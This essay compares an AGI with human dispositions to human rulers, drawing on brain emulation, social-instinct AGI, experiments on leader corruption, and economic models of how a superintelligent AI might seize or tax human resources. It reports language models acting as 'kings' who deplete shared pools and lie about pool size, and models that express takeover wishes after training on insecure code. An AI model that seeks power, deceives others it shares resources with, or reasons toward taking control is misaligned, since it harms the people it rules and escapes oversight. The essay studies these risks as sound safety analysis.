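# How an AGI with human dispositions would differ from a human ruler

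## What the comparison with human rulers assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do most of what people and organisations do, such as making plans and changing them when they fail, running companies, and inventing new science. Nobody knows what goals such a system would have. Some researchers hope to give it humanlike motives, since people at least sometimes treat one another well. Many people look to history to judge whether such an AGI could be trusted with great power. Rulers with few checks on them have often become tyrants, and the historian Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely has become a proverb. The inference is that power would corrupt an AGI with human motives as it has corrupted people.

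In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people behave badly when they have unchecked power over others, and expects no better of an AGI with human social motives. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if human decency depends on some chance that others will notice misdeeds, programmers could look for the mechanism and perhaps adjust it. A single leader's example shows at most that corruption is avoidable, and the optimist admits that Lee's power was less than absolute. Byrnes says he was undecided for a long time, but he now thinks that some good motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power,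 though only in a certain kind of set-up.

Both speakers take the AGI's power for granted. Byrnes imagines a research group that already has a powerful AGI and straightforward ways of making it far more powerful, in a world where a superintelligent system could disempower humanity if it wanted to. The comparison with rulers starts after the AGI has gained great power, whether people handed over authority across many years or the AGI seized control in a week.

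### Three routes to human dispositions

Engineers could in principle build an AGI with human dispositions by copying a brain, programming in the drives behind human social life, or training a system on what people write and do. These systems would differ greatly in how closely they resembled a person.

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to make a working software copy of a particular brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers would record the activity of neurons in the living brain, then preserve, slice and image the dead tissue to trace its wiring. They would then fit a computer model to both sets of data and connect it to a real or simulated body. The report calls such a model an "emulation" only if it behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons, while a "simulation" need only match the original's outputs.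 For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

If emulation worked, it would give the closest match of the three. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that the copy would be indistinguishable from the original, and would therefore inherit the scanned person's traits before its own experiences began to change it. An emulated ruler would thus begin with a particular person's ambitions and grudges. Nobody is close to demonstrating such fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues place human-scale emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses measures about one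 cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Specialists also disagree about which biological details a faithful copy needs. Most current models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond, and an emulation that reproduced the wiring but got this chemistry wrong might well differ from its original in temper.

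Byrnes's own work concerns a route that copies the brain's general design rather than any particular person's brain. By "brain-like AGI" he means a hypothetical AGI that learns and plans by the same broad algorithms as the human brain. He classes these algorithms as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The system also builds a model of the world, which it uses to predict the results of a plan before trying it, and learns to estimate how well things are going. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. In a brain-like AGI, programmers could write whatever reward function they liked into the source code.

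The human counterpart of a reward function is our innate drives, the sources of reward that make eating when hungry good and pain bad. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this smaller part as mostly hardwired and as the source of the goals and reward signals that shape learning elsewhere in the brain. In Byrnes's deliberately crude illustration, a human brainstem might send a reward for high social status where a squirrel's sends one for burying nuts, so similar learning machinery produces different behaviour. A drive is different from a goal such as getting out of debt, which develops from innate drives and what a person has learned about money.

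A brain-like AGI therefore need not have human motives. Byrnes expects any such system to need something like curiosity, at least early in training, to learn enough to be competent. He does not expect it to have compassion, guilt, hunger or a fear of spiders unless somebody works out how those drives operate and persuades developers to include them. Programmers could also include a drive that no animal has had, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. He points to high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a mind can understand the world well without the usual social instincts.

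Byrnes uses the term "social-instinct AGI" for a brain-like AGI whose programmers have given it innate drives modelled on those behind human social and moral feeling. He would most like to include Sympathy Reward, which makes another's pleasure rewarding, and Approval Reward, which makes it rewarding to be thought well of. He would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, and he lists lust for power among the instincts that designers would probably not want. If this editing succeeded, the comparison with human rulers would be somewhat weaker even before the AGI governed anything. But Byrnes warns that the editing could have side effects, and that some likeable drives may be impossible to separate from dangerous ones. Even a successful social-instinct AGI would share only some human drives and would not have a human life history.

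The remaining route, learning from human behaviour, is the only one with working products. A large language model first learns to predict how a passage of text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that to do this well the model has to represent the beliefs and aims of the text's writers and the people in it. Further training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Their evidence includes behaviour that no developer seems to have asked for. A version of Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic, was running a vending business when it told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, in a navy blazer and red tie. In other experiments, models trained to write insecure code went on to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and his co-authors argue that a malicious person is more likely to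 sabotage code unprompted, so training a model to do this makes its whole character more malicious.

It is hard to say how closely such a character matches a human being. Marks and colleagues expect its vices to look familiar, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. But language models also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a model that portrays its character imperfectly, and they leave open whether something other than the character might be steering the system. As in the diary example, a model that has learned from what people say and do may also fail to behave like a person in circumstances that its training text hardly covers. Few texts describe ruling without equals from the ruler's point of view, but there are many accounts of tyrants by other people, so a model in that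 position might fall back on the archetype of the tyrant. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect from stories about AI. Early in their training, assistants sometimes express the desire to take over the world and make paperclips, a stock goal of the misaligned machine.

### The easy argument and the hard one

Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that a social-instinct AGI would behave as its designers hope. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so observations of people also apply to it. The hard argument requires explaining how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral judgement and conduct, then using that explanation to predict what a particular design would do in particular circumstances. Byrnes says the explanation would fill a whole textbook, which nobody has written yet.

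The inference from corrupt rulers is that an AGI with human dispositions would go wrong as people do, because it would resemble them. The hopeful argument is that the AGI would be kind for the same reason. Both depend on the premise that no difference between the AGI and a human is relevant to the outcome, so any difference that undermines confidence in a kind AGI also undermines confidence in a predictably tyrannical one.

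Byrnes thinks the premise is almost certainly false for a social-instinct AGI. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers are unlikely to reconstruct the brain's social circuitry completely; he suggests they might realistically hope to understand the fifth of it that accounts for most human social behaviour. They could also give the system ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull. He does not know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness among people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range.

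An AGI could also think much faster than a human ruler. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if programmers ran brain algorithms ten thousand times less efficiently than the brain does, an AGI would still run a thousand times faster. At that rate it would go through twenty years of experience in about a week. Byrnes stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher. An AGI may also be able to alter its own code more easily than people can alter their brains, so it could make a youthful desire permanent before experience changed it.

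Whole brain emulation comes closest to meeting the premise of an AGI with human dispositions, but even then the premise would hold only for the first moments. The copy would have a human character because it was copied from a human, but as soon as somebody switched it on, it would be in a position no human has occupied.

The history of rulers is still useful. Humans are the only available example of human drives in power, and Byrnes counts it as an advantage of human-like designs that experience with people helps researchers think of ways those designs could fail. History can show that a certain failure is possible, and sometimes how it happens. Estimating how likely the same failure is in an AGI requires at least part of the hard argument.

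### Disposition and situation

The hard argument requires a distinction between an agent's disposition and its situation. Its disposition is what it finds rewarding and the values and habits that have grown out of those rewards. Its situation is the circumstances in which it acts, including who can harm it, whose help it needs, who will hear about what it does, and how long it can expect to last.

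Neither innate drives nor circumstances alone can explain conduct. People have sometimes raised chimpanzees or wolves as members of a human family, and Byrnes observes that this often ends in serious injury, because the household cannot supply drives that the animal lacks. Feral children and the neglected infants of Romania's orphanages had ordinary human drives, but their surroundings damaged them badly. Circumstances also shape people after childhood. Byrnes compares programmers to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. A brain-like AGI would keep learning in the same way, so holding power could eventually change the disposition that its designers had tested.

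Every ruler so far has had both a human disposition and a human situation, so it is hard to separate their effects using history. Some circumstances have varied. Rulers have been old or young, and some have depended on a handful of generals while others needed millions of voters. Comparing these rulers can suggest what effect a given circumstance has. But no ruler has been free of ageing or able to govern without anyone else's cooperation, so any conclusion about an AGI in that position has to extrapolate beyond the evidence.

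An AGI's drives can also fail to match its circumstances in ways that a person's do not. A human ruler is disposed to fear death and is in a situation where death is certain. An emulated person might keep that fear while facing little danger, and a social-instinct AGI might face a real risk of deletion but have no innate dread of it.

### Corrupting pressures and natural limits

A corrupting pressure is a feature of a ruler's make-up or circumstances that pushes towards the abuse of power. A natural limit is a feature of human life that ends or restrains a ruler's power, although nobody designed it to. Courts and elections also restrain rulers, but they aren't natural limits because people designed them to do so.

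The same condition can make a ruler both crueler and more cautious. A ruler who fears being killed may imprison rivals, trust only relatives, and treat every critic as a possible assassin. The fear may also stop him from ruining a powerful family or humiliating his own guards, since they could take revenge. And if somebody does kill him, his rule ends. An AGI that nobody could kill would lack this reason for cruelty and this reason for caution, and if it ruled badly, its rule could not end this way. Which of these differences matters more depends on how strongly each effect operates in human rule, and on whether anything else in the AGI's situation would have the same effects.

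Human rulers age and die, and their successors may want different things. They have bodies that other people can injure. They depend on supporters, soldiers and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. They also care what the people around them think and can be shamed by them. An AGI might be free of some or all of these conditions. It might also be able to run copies of itself, as no human ruler could, and give them the offices that a human government has to fill with other people.

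## Why power corrupts people, and which causes an AGI would inherit

Suppose a minister enters office with a good reputation and ten years later is selling contracts to his relatives. He may have had an inborn appetite for advantage that showed only once he had power. His hormones may have made the rewards of office more tempting. The office may have given him more to steal and fewer people to answer to, in which case many others would have done the same in his place. Or he may have been crooked all along and sought the job for that reason. Engineers who copied human drives into a machine would copy the appetite. They could leave out the hormones, and the temptations would depend on the machine's position.

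### Evolved drives

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to abuse power. A young revolutionary sincerely believes that the present rulers are corrupt and that he would do better. He wins and then, without having planned to, behaves much as they did. His ancestors did the same and left more descendants because of it, so he inherited both the early conviction and the tendency to abuse power once he has it.

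Yudkowsky concludes that people should distrust their own judgement about seizing power. Evolution would have made seizing power seem best for the tribe whether or not it was, so that impression is poor evidence. He therefore recommends a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. He thinks a well-designed AI would not need the rule, because the tendency to be corrupted is a "specific biological adaptation" that would not appear by itself in the code of a Friendly AI (his name for an AI designed to be reliably benevolent).

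This reassurance depends on the AI lacking the inherited circuits, so the same reasoning is grounds for worry about an AGI that copies human drives. A whole brain emulation would contain whatever circuits the scanned person had. For a social-instinct AGI, the outcome depends on whether the tendency to be corrupted by power is a separate drive that designers could omit. Byrnes would leave out lust for power, but Yudkowsky's revolutionary may start out without any. He feels indignation on other people's behalf, which is close to the fellow feeling Byrnes wants to keep. Designers who tested an AGI before it had power might find the same sincere concern, and would have no warning if power later changed it.

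The evolutionary story has weaknesses. Phil Goetz, a commenter on the essay, objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that the adaptation existed, defined "corrupt", or given any reason to believe that people in power are more corrupt than everyone else. Another commenter suggested that the cycle of revolution might have persisted merely because it did our ancestors no harm. Yudkowsky has conceded that the story needs reworking to fit hunter-gatherer bands, which seem to have stopped any one man from rising far above the others. If the adaptation doesn't exist, an AGI with human drives has no such flaw to inherit. But Yudkowsky's argument that an AI without human drives would be immune also fails, because rulers must then go wrong for some other reason, which might apply to that AI too.

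Stuart Armstrong, also commenting, proposed an explanation that needs no special circuit. A builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but a politician who does the same is corrupt. On this view, people become corrupt when they gain power and keep behaving as they always have. Another commenter replied that the politician's favours are a different act because he uses public resources. That is true, but the loyalty behind them may be the same. Ordinary human partiality would be enough to make an AGI go wrong in this way. A personal assistant that always takes its user's side is doing its job, but the same habit would be a serious abuse in a system that allocates a country's hospital beds.

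### Experiments with human leaders

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, define corruption as the abuse of power for personal gain, against social or moral norms. They point out that it is hard to tell whether power causes corruption by observing real officials, because corrupt people may be the ones who seek office. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power themselves, but in many earlier experiments participants only imagined having power or recalled having it. Such participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see, the stakes are usually small, and imagined power may not affect people as real power does.

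Psychologists have linked power to ignoring advice, overconfidence and reduced compassion. A 2003 theory by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson connects power with a readiness to pursue rewards, and powerlessness with inhibition. Bendahan and colleagues predicted from this literature that powerful leaders would disregard social norms and take more for themselves, and they tested the prediction with real money.

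Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers sitting in the same room, who had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option that brought them 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers. Of the leaders with one follower and no extra option, an estimated 39 per cent chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The figure was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the extra option, and 78 per cent with both.

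A second experiment, with 168 leaders, ran for fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the leaders learned this before they started. Every leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after another five they also received the more lucrative selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness in the poll, Bendahan and colleagues found that 47 per cent of those whose power had stayed low never took a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who had gained power.

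These are large effects, and random assignment means that the extra power caused them. It is less clear that power changed the leaders' characters. The researchers describe the choice with a simple formula. Let *x* be the amount a leader takes and *n* the most that others regard as acceptable. The leader gains *l* for each unit taken, and feels a psychological cost *k* for each unit beyond *n*. Starting from an endowment *L*, the leader's satisfaction is

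*L* + *lx* − *k* · max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Breaking the norm is worthwhile for a leader whenever *l*, the gain per unit, is greater than *k*, the discomfort per unit at other people's losses. A leader with an *l* of 5 and a *k* of 6 will stop at the norm, but will go past it if *k* falls to 4. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power lowers *k*.

The experiments did not measure *k*, and the extra power also changed the leaders' options. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, so leaders with three followers may have felt they were doing little harm to anyone. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it to an official who steals a little from every taxpayer. The additional option also tripled the possible gain. A leader might therefore have behaved worse even if their concern for others had not changed.

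If power dulls sympathy through some mechanism in the brain, an emulation would probably inherit the mechanism, while a social-instinct AGI would inherit it only if the drives its designers copied worked the same way. If the leaders were responding to larger gains and to harm spread more thinly across people, any AGI that wanted something for itself could respond similarly, whatever its drives were modelled on. But an AGI with no use for food or luxury would have less reason to loot a treasury, unless the money helped it do something else.

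Good character only partly protected the leaders. Those who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire behaved less selfishly at the start, but gaining power seemed to affect them as much as anyone else. The experiment had 168 leaders, so it could have missed a modest protective effect. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by DeCelles and colleagues, who found that power made people more likely to act in their own interest if being moral mattered little to their self-image. Perhaps a moral self-image protects people in a way that honesty does not, or perhaps the results differ because the two groups measured character and power differently. Neither result would justify assuming that an emulation of an honest person's brain would stay honest in office.

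### Hormones

Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the leaders' saliva. Gaining power increased selfish choices more among leaders with high testosterone. In their statistical model, the effect of power on the growth of selfish behaviour was 1.91 for leaders one standard deviation above the average testosterone level and 0.81 for those one standard deviation below it. They suggest that the hormone makes people more sensitive to rewards and less attentive to what others feel. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports a later experiment that linked higher testosterone with a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

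Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random but only measured testosterone, so something else that accompanies high testosterone could explain why power corrupted people with high levels more. They argue that this is unlikely to matter much, because a person's testosterone level is stable and partly heritable. Even if they are right, testosterone only strengthened the effect, because power also corrupted people with low levels.

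An AGI would have no glands to produce testosterone. Somebody emulating a brain would still have to decide which chemical signals the simulated neurons received, and could in principle keep the equivalent of testosterone low. The designers of a social-instinct AGI could omit the signal. A language model has no equivalent, though it might imitate the behaviour of people, who do have testosterone. Testosterone is one of the few causes of corruption that engineers might reduce without first understanding how moral judgement works, but the results for leaders with low testosterone suggest that much of the effect of power would remain.

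### Incentives that need no human drive

Goetz asked whether general facts about competition, rather than our species' particular history, might explain why the powerful behave badly. Another commenter answered that an AI would not need the inborn habits that evolution gave animals, because it could work out that an action was useful and do it only while it stayed useful. Goetz replied that this made no difference if circumstances rewarded corrupt behaviour, since an AI that reasoned its way to corruption in a millisecond would be as dangerous as one that had inherited it. The other commenter agreed that this could happen.

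Philosophers of AI have since developed the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend a version of it in *Misalignment or misuse?*. Power and resources would help an AGI achieve most of the goals it might have, and would make it harder for anyone to interfere. An AGI with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control from people even if it took no pleasure in ruling them.

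One objection is that moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power does, and that pursuing extreme power has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. Someone who wants to have fun tonight needs little power, but an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible in the world could always use more. Another objection is that an AGI might act on a bundle of habits rather than pursue any goal consistently, as people often do. They answer that it could still plan, and that training would tend to preserve habits useful for gaining power. They regard the argument as credible but not established, and think settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

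If the argument is right, an AGI could seek power without human drives, so removing lust for power from a social-instinct AGI would not be enough to prevent power-seeking. Such an AGI might care about people and want power to help them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI convinced that it was humanity's only protection against hostile AIs. It might judge that killing a million people was justified if this let it keep protecting the rest. Another commenter thought the AI would rarely face such a choice, since a system with no rivals could stay in control without killing on that scale.

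That reply also shows how much the incentive depends on the situation. Many of the cruelties human rulers commit help keep them in power, and fear of overthrow gives even a mild ruler reasons to commit them. Instrumental convergence can explain why an insecure AGI would crush its opponents, but not why a secure one would enjoy humiliating people who posed no threat to it. That kind of cruelty would have to come from the AGI's drives or from what it had learned.

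### Who ends up with power

Most rulers wanted power and defeated other people who wanted it. Hereditary monarchs are a partial exception, since some came to the throne without seeking it. If ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to win, history would contain many bad rulers even if power changed nobody. An AGI would avoid this cause of bad government if people gave it authority for reasons other than winning such a contest.

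Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and so does ordinary life when nobody is watching. AI developers mostly try to reward honesty and kindness, and they can monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson is less sure about later systems, because a growing share of their training may consist of automated tasks that reward getting things done.

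A person or AI that took over the world would probably not be typical of its kind. Davidson suspects that such a person would tend to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Such an AI would be one whose developers had failed to make it accept human control. Its other values might have gone wrong too, and they could be stranger than any human's. Davidson treats this as a reason for concern, but not a decisive one. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and cooperation than on its ultimate goals, so an AI might lack that respect and still have fairly decent goals. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but describes his note as rough and his confidence as limited.

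Davidson's conclusion applies poorly to an AGI with human dispositions. He argues partly that people in power may act out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But an emulation could have both motives, and a social-instinct AGI would lack them only if its designers managed to leave out the drives behind them. Davidson also suggests that a dictator whose position was secure might behave better than expected, because people with dark-triad traits often do harm as a means to an end and would have less need to. That could also be true of an emulation, but someone who enjoys doing harm would still have a reason to do it.

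AGIs would go through their own selection process. If a wealthy founder paid to have his brain scanned so that he could run his company for ever, the resulting ruler would have the usual ruler's history of seeking power, but an emulation of a volunteer picked by lot would not. People handing over authority in stages would presumably prefer systems that seemed competent and trustworthy. This would favour trustworthy systems, but also any that wanted power and understood how to seem trustworthy.

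Selection cannot fully explain human corruption, because Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random and the leaders still took more when they had more power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Nobody has been able to test this, but if it is true, choosing a ruler at random would be less of a safeguard than it seems.

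### Language models given power

Researchers can give power to language models much more easily than to people, and have begun to do so. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports tests based on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other must accept the result. The models often showed a strong preference for fairness. But their behaviour also changed significantly with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, so a model that divides money fairly under one prompt may not do so under another.

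Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had models play a longer game. Four agents, normally all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round they take money from the pool, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Together the four can take $60 from a full pool every round without depleting it.

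In one version the agents have equal power. In another, one of them is a "boss" who chooses last, after seeing what the others have taken, but has the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the final version the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. On average, the share of games that lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. In the six models that Borah examined for lying, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

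Results varied widely between models. The pool survived every game with an ordinary king when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played, but it collapsed in the first round every time with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The peasants were sometimes to blame too. With o4-mini, another OpenAI model, they took more than a sustainable share in every round. With GPT-5, they often reasoned that restraint was pointless when the king could take whatever they left.

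Emptying the pool early was also a bad way for a king to make money. If three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, $75 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game, while one who takes $15 earns $20 and can earn that again in each remaining round if the peasants continue as before. When Borah separately asked six of the models to choose between immediate gain and a sustainable strategy, they picked the sustainable one at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini passed such tests and still emptied the pool. In one game, its stated reason for taking $72 of the remaining $78 was to maximise its payoff. This looks more like a failure to apply what it got right in the tests than like cunning self-interest.

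Language models might also behave badly as kings because they have read about bad kings. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything, and GPT-4o still kept the pool going, so the word "king" does not seem to explain either model's behaviour. They could still have been imitating people in other ways, since their training text presumably describes many selfish choices in economic games.

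Borah compares the models with 19 human kings from an earlier experiment, who took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o took $17.40, GPT-5 took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. But the people played only once, so unlike the models, they had no later rounds to protect. The figures also appear to contain an error, because Borah lists the human peasants as leaving $13.41 in the pool, which is less than the kings then took from it.

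These experiments show that the same model can behave differently when its position changes. GPT-5 gave mostly cooperative reasons for its choices when it played a boss, but no cooperative reasons when it played a king who could lie. But the games used imaginary dollars, so they reveal little about what a model would do with an army. The models also did not learn from one game to the next, so the results cannot show whether years in power would gradually change a system's values, as Byrnes thinks could happen to a brain-like AGI.

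Good conduct in the game is also hard to interpret. In the king games that GPT-4o and o3 kept going to the end, the king took little in the early rounds, then took a large share in the twelfth, when no future pool remained to preserve. A ruler who cared about the others might have held back early, but so would a selfish ruler who expected to be there for the next round.

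## Death and ageing: what a ruler's lifespan does to conduct and tenure

A selfish ruler has a reason to take less from his subjects now only if he expects to gain from it later. Human rulers have limited time to benefit, since they grow old and die even if nobody overthrows them. An AGI that did not age might therefore treat its subjects better than a mortal ruler would, out of self-interest. But if it ruled badly, it might continue for much longer.

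### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next gang will steal whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls a village and keeps other thieves away. Taking the seed corn would leave him nothing to steal next year, so he takes a share of each harvest and leaves the villagers enough to make planting worthwhile. They are better off than they were under roving bandits, although their ruler cares no more about them. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) uses "stationary bandits" for dictators who take power to collect as much wealth as possible through taxation.

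*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) analysed how much such a ruler would take. A higher tax rate gives him a larger share of what people produce, but they produce less. Suppose a country's output is 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 40 per cent raises 24, 50 per cent raises 25, and 60 per cent raises 24 again, so even a purely greedy ruler stops at 50. He also has a reason to pay for roads and irrigation. Since he collects half of any extra output, a road that costs him 1 is worth building if it adds more than 2 to output.

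This restraint depends on the ruler's time horizon, meaning how far ahead he expects to gain or lose from what he does now. Suppose that restraint earns him 1 a year for as long as he rules. He discounts future income at a rate *r*, and *h* is his hazard rate, the chance per year that he loses power. The chance that he is still ruling after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and income at that date is worth e^(−*rt*) of its face value to him now. Adding up the income over all future years gives restraint a present value of

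1 / (*r* + *h*).

He could instead seize everything, which would bring him 8 at once and nothing afterwards. If *r* is 0.03 and *h* is 0.12, restraint is worth 6.7, so he seizes everything. If *h* is only 0.09, restraint is worth 8.3, so he waits. These numbers are only an illustration, but a modest change in life expectancy could alter a ruler's conduct in this way without altering his character. If natural death accounted for 0.03 of the higher *h*, abolishing it would be enough to make him wait.

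The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year. A ruler who instead knew exactly when he would lose power, and faced no other danger, would do best to tax moderately until just before that date and then take everything. Each year he delayed the seizure would earn him 1 and cost him about 0.24, the yearly discount on 8.

### A superintelligent tax collector

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. If a government can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI is better off buying the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish.

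If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people may be able to move between them. An AI that takes everything will then lose some of its producers to a rival that takes less, so it has a reason to take only a moderate amount. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". If a single AI controls everyone, people cannot leave, but they will produce less once they learn that they will lose everything they make, so the AI again has a reason to tax them rather than take everything.

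Both cases lead to the same condition. Let *S* be what the AI gains in the first year by seizing everything, *s* what it can take in each later year from the reduced output, and *T* what it gets every year by taking a moderate share. The discount factor δ is the present value of 1 unit of next year's income. The AI does at least as well by restraint if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With the bandit's figures, *S* is 8, *T* is 1 and *s* is 0, so δ must be at least 0.875. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because backups would give it an unlimited lifespan and nearly all of its existence would lie in the future.

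But a long life lowers only *h*, the risk of losing power, and does not by itself reduce *r*, the ruler's impatience. A whole brain emulation would start with the scanned person's impatience and might experience time much faster than its subjects did. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain and discounted by 3 per cent for each year of experienced time, *r* would be 30 per calendar year, and restraint that earned 1 a year would have a present value of only about 0.03. Waiting for the next harvest would feel like waiting for centuries. Nobody knows whether such a mind would discount by its own time or by the calendar. The programmers of a brain-like AGI might be able to choose which.

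Thompson's argument also requires people to remain worth taxing. Thompson suggests that an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might still leave the mining to them and use its own processing power for harder problems. But people also use land and energy. If machines could produce more with the same land and energy, the AI's yearly income after seizing everything, *s*, could exceed its income from taxes, *T*. Seizing everything would then be more profitable than taxing, however patient the AI was, and a longer horizon would only increase the gain from replacing people. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them as a side effect, and suggests that they might pay it to stop. That would work only if they still owned something that the AI wanted and could not more easily take.

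Even where the argument holds, it offers subjects little protection. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and expects it to provide healthcare and education if these made its slaves more productive. It would have no such reason to care for people too old or ill to work. An AGI with human dispositions might also want things other than output. If it enjoyed humiliating its subjects, it might do so even when this reduced its revenue.

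### What secure autocrats have done

Human autocrats have not always behaved like prudent bandits. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) cites the economist James Robinson's objection that some autocrats ruined economies in which they had a large stake. Robinson argued that property rights and the rule of law help a country develop but threaten a dictator's hold on power, so a dictator may prefer a poor country that he controls to a rich one that he might lose. An AGI that nobody could overthrow would not have this reason to keep its subjects poor. The paper also notes that Robinson's account fails to explain the autocrats who protected property and saw fast growth.

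The evidence on rulers' time horizons is mixed. *No Country for Old Men* models a dictator who spreads a country's resources over his reign, and predicts slower growth when his risk of death or overthrow rises. Data on dictators from 116 countries supported the prediction, after allowing for fixed differences between countries, years and individual dictators. But growth may also slow because an ageing dictator becomes less competent.

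Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, found that seriously ill leaders improved growth. They argue that these leaders were trying to stay in power for the short time they had left. A dying ruler may govern better if plundering the country would get him removed before he dies. An AGI that expected to lose power soon, but needed no supporters in the meantime, would not have this incentive to govern well.

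Olson suggested that dynasties lengthen rulers' horizons, because a king who expects his son to inherit has a stake in harvests after his own death. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017, reviewed by Millemaci and colleagues) found faster growth under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the ruler were weak. Hereditary leaders made up just 6.4 per cent of their sample. If the pattern is real, a long horizon matters most when little else restrains the ruler, as with an all-powerful AGI.

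Millemaci and colleagues asked whether successful autocrats cared about their people. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, perhaps because a few autocrats are unusually benevolent. If so, some autocracies should also do unusually well on health, education and other public goods. They combined several such indicators into a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies scored higher in every decade, by more than 0.85 standard deviations. They were also at least as likely as autocracies to exceed any given score.

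The researchers conclude that fast growth in some autocracies probably came from the regime's self-interest. They infer motives from results, so a well-meaning but incompetent autocrat would also score badly. There were exceptions. Singapore, once led by the optimist's example, Lee Kuan Yew, scored highly in the most recent decade. Still, the general pattern fits stationary bandits, who invest in their subjects' output but have less reason to invest in other things that make their subjects' lives go well.

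### How much longer an unageing ruler would last

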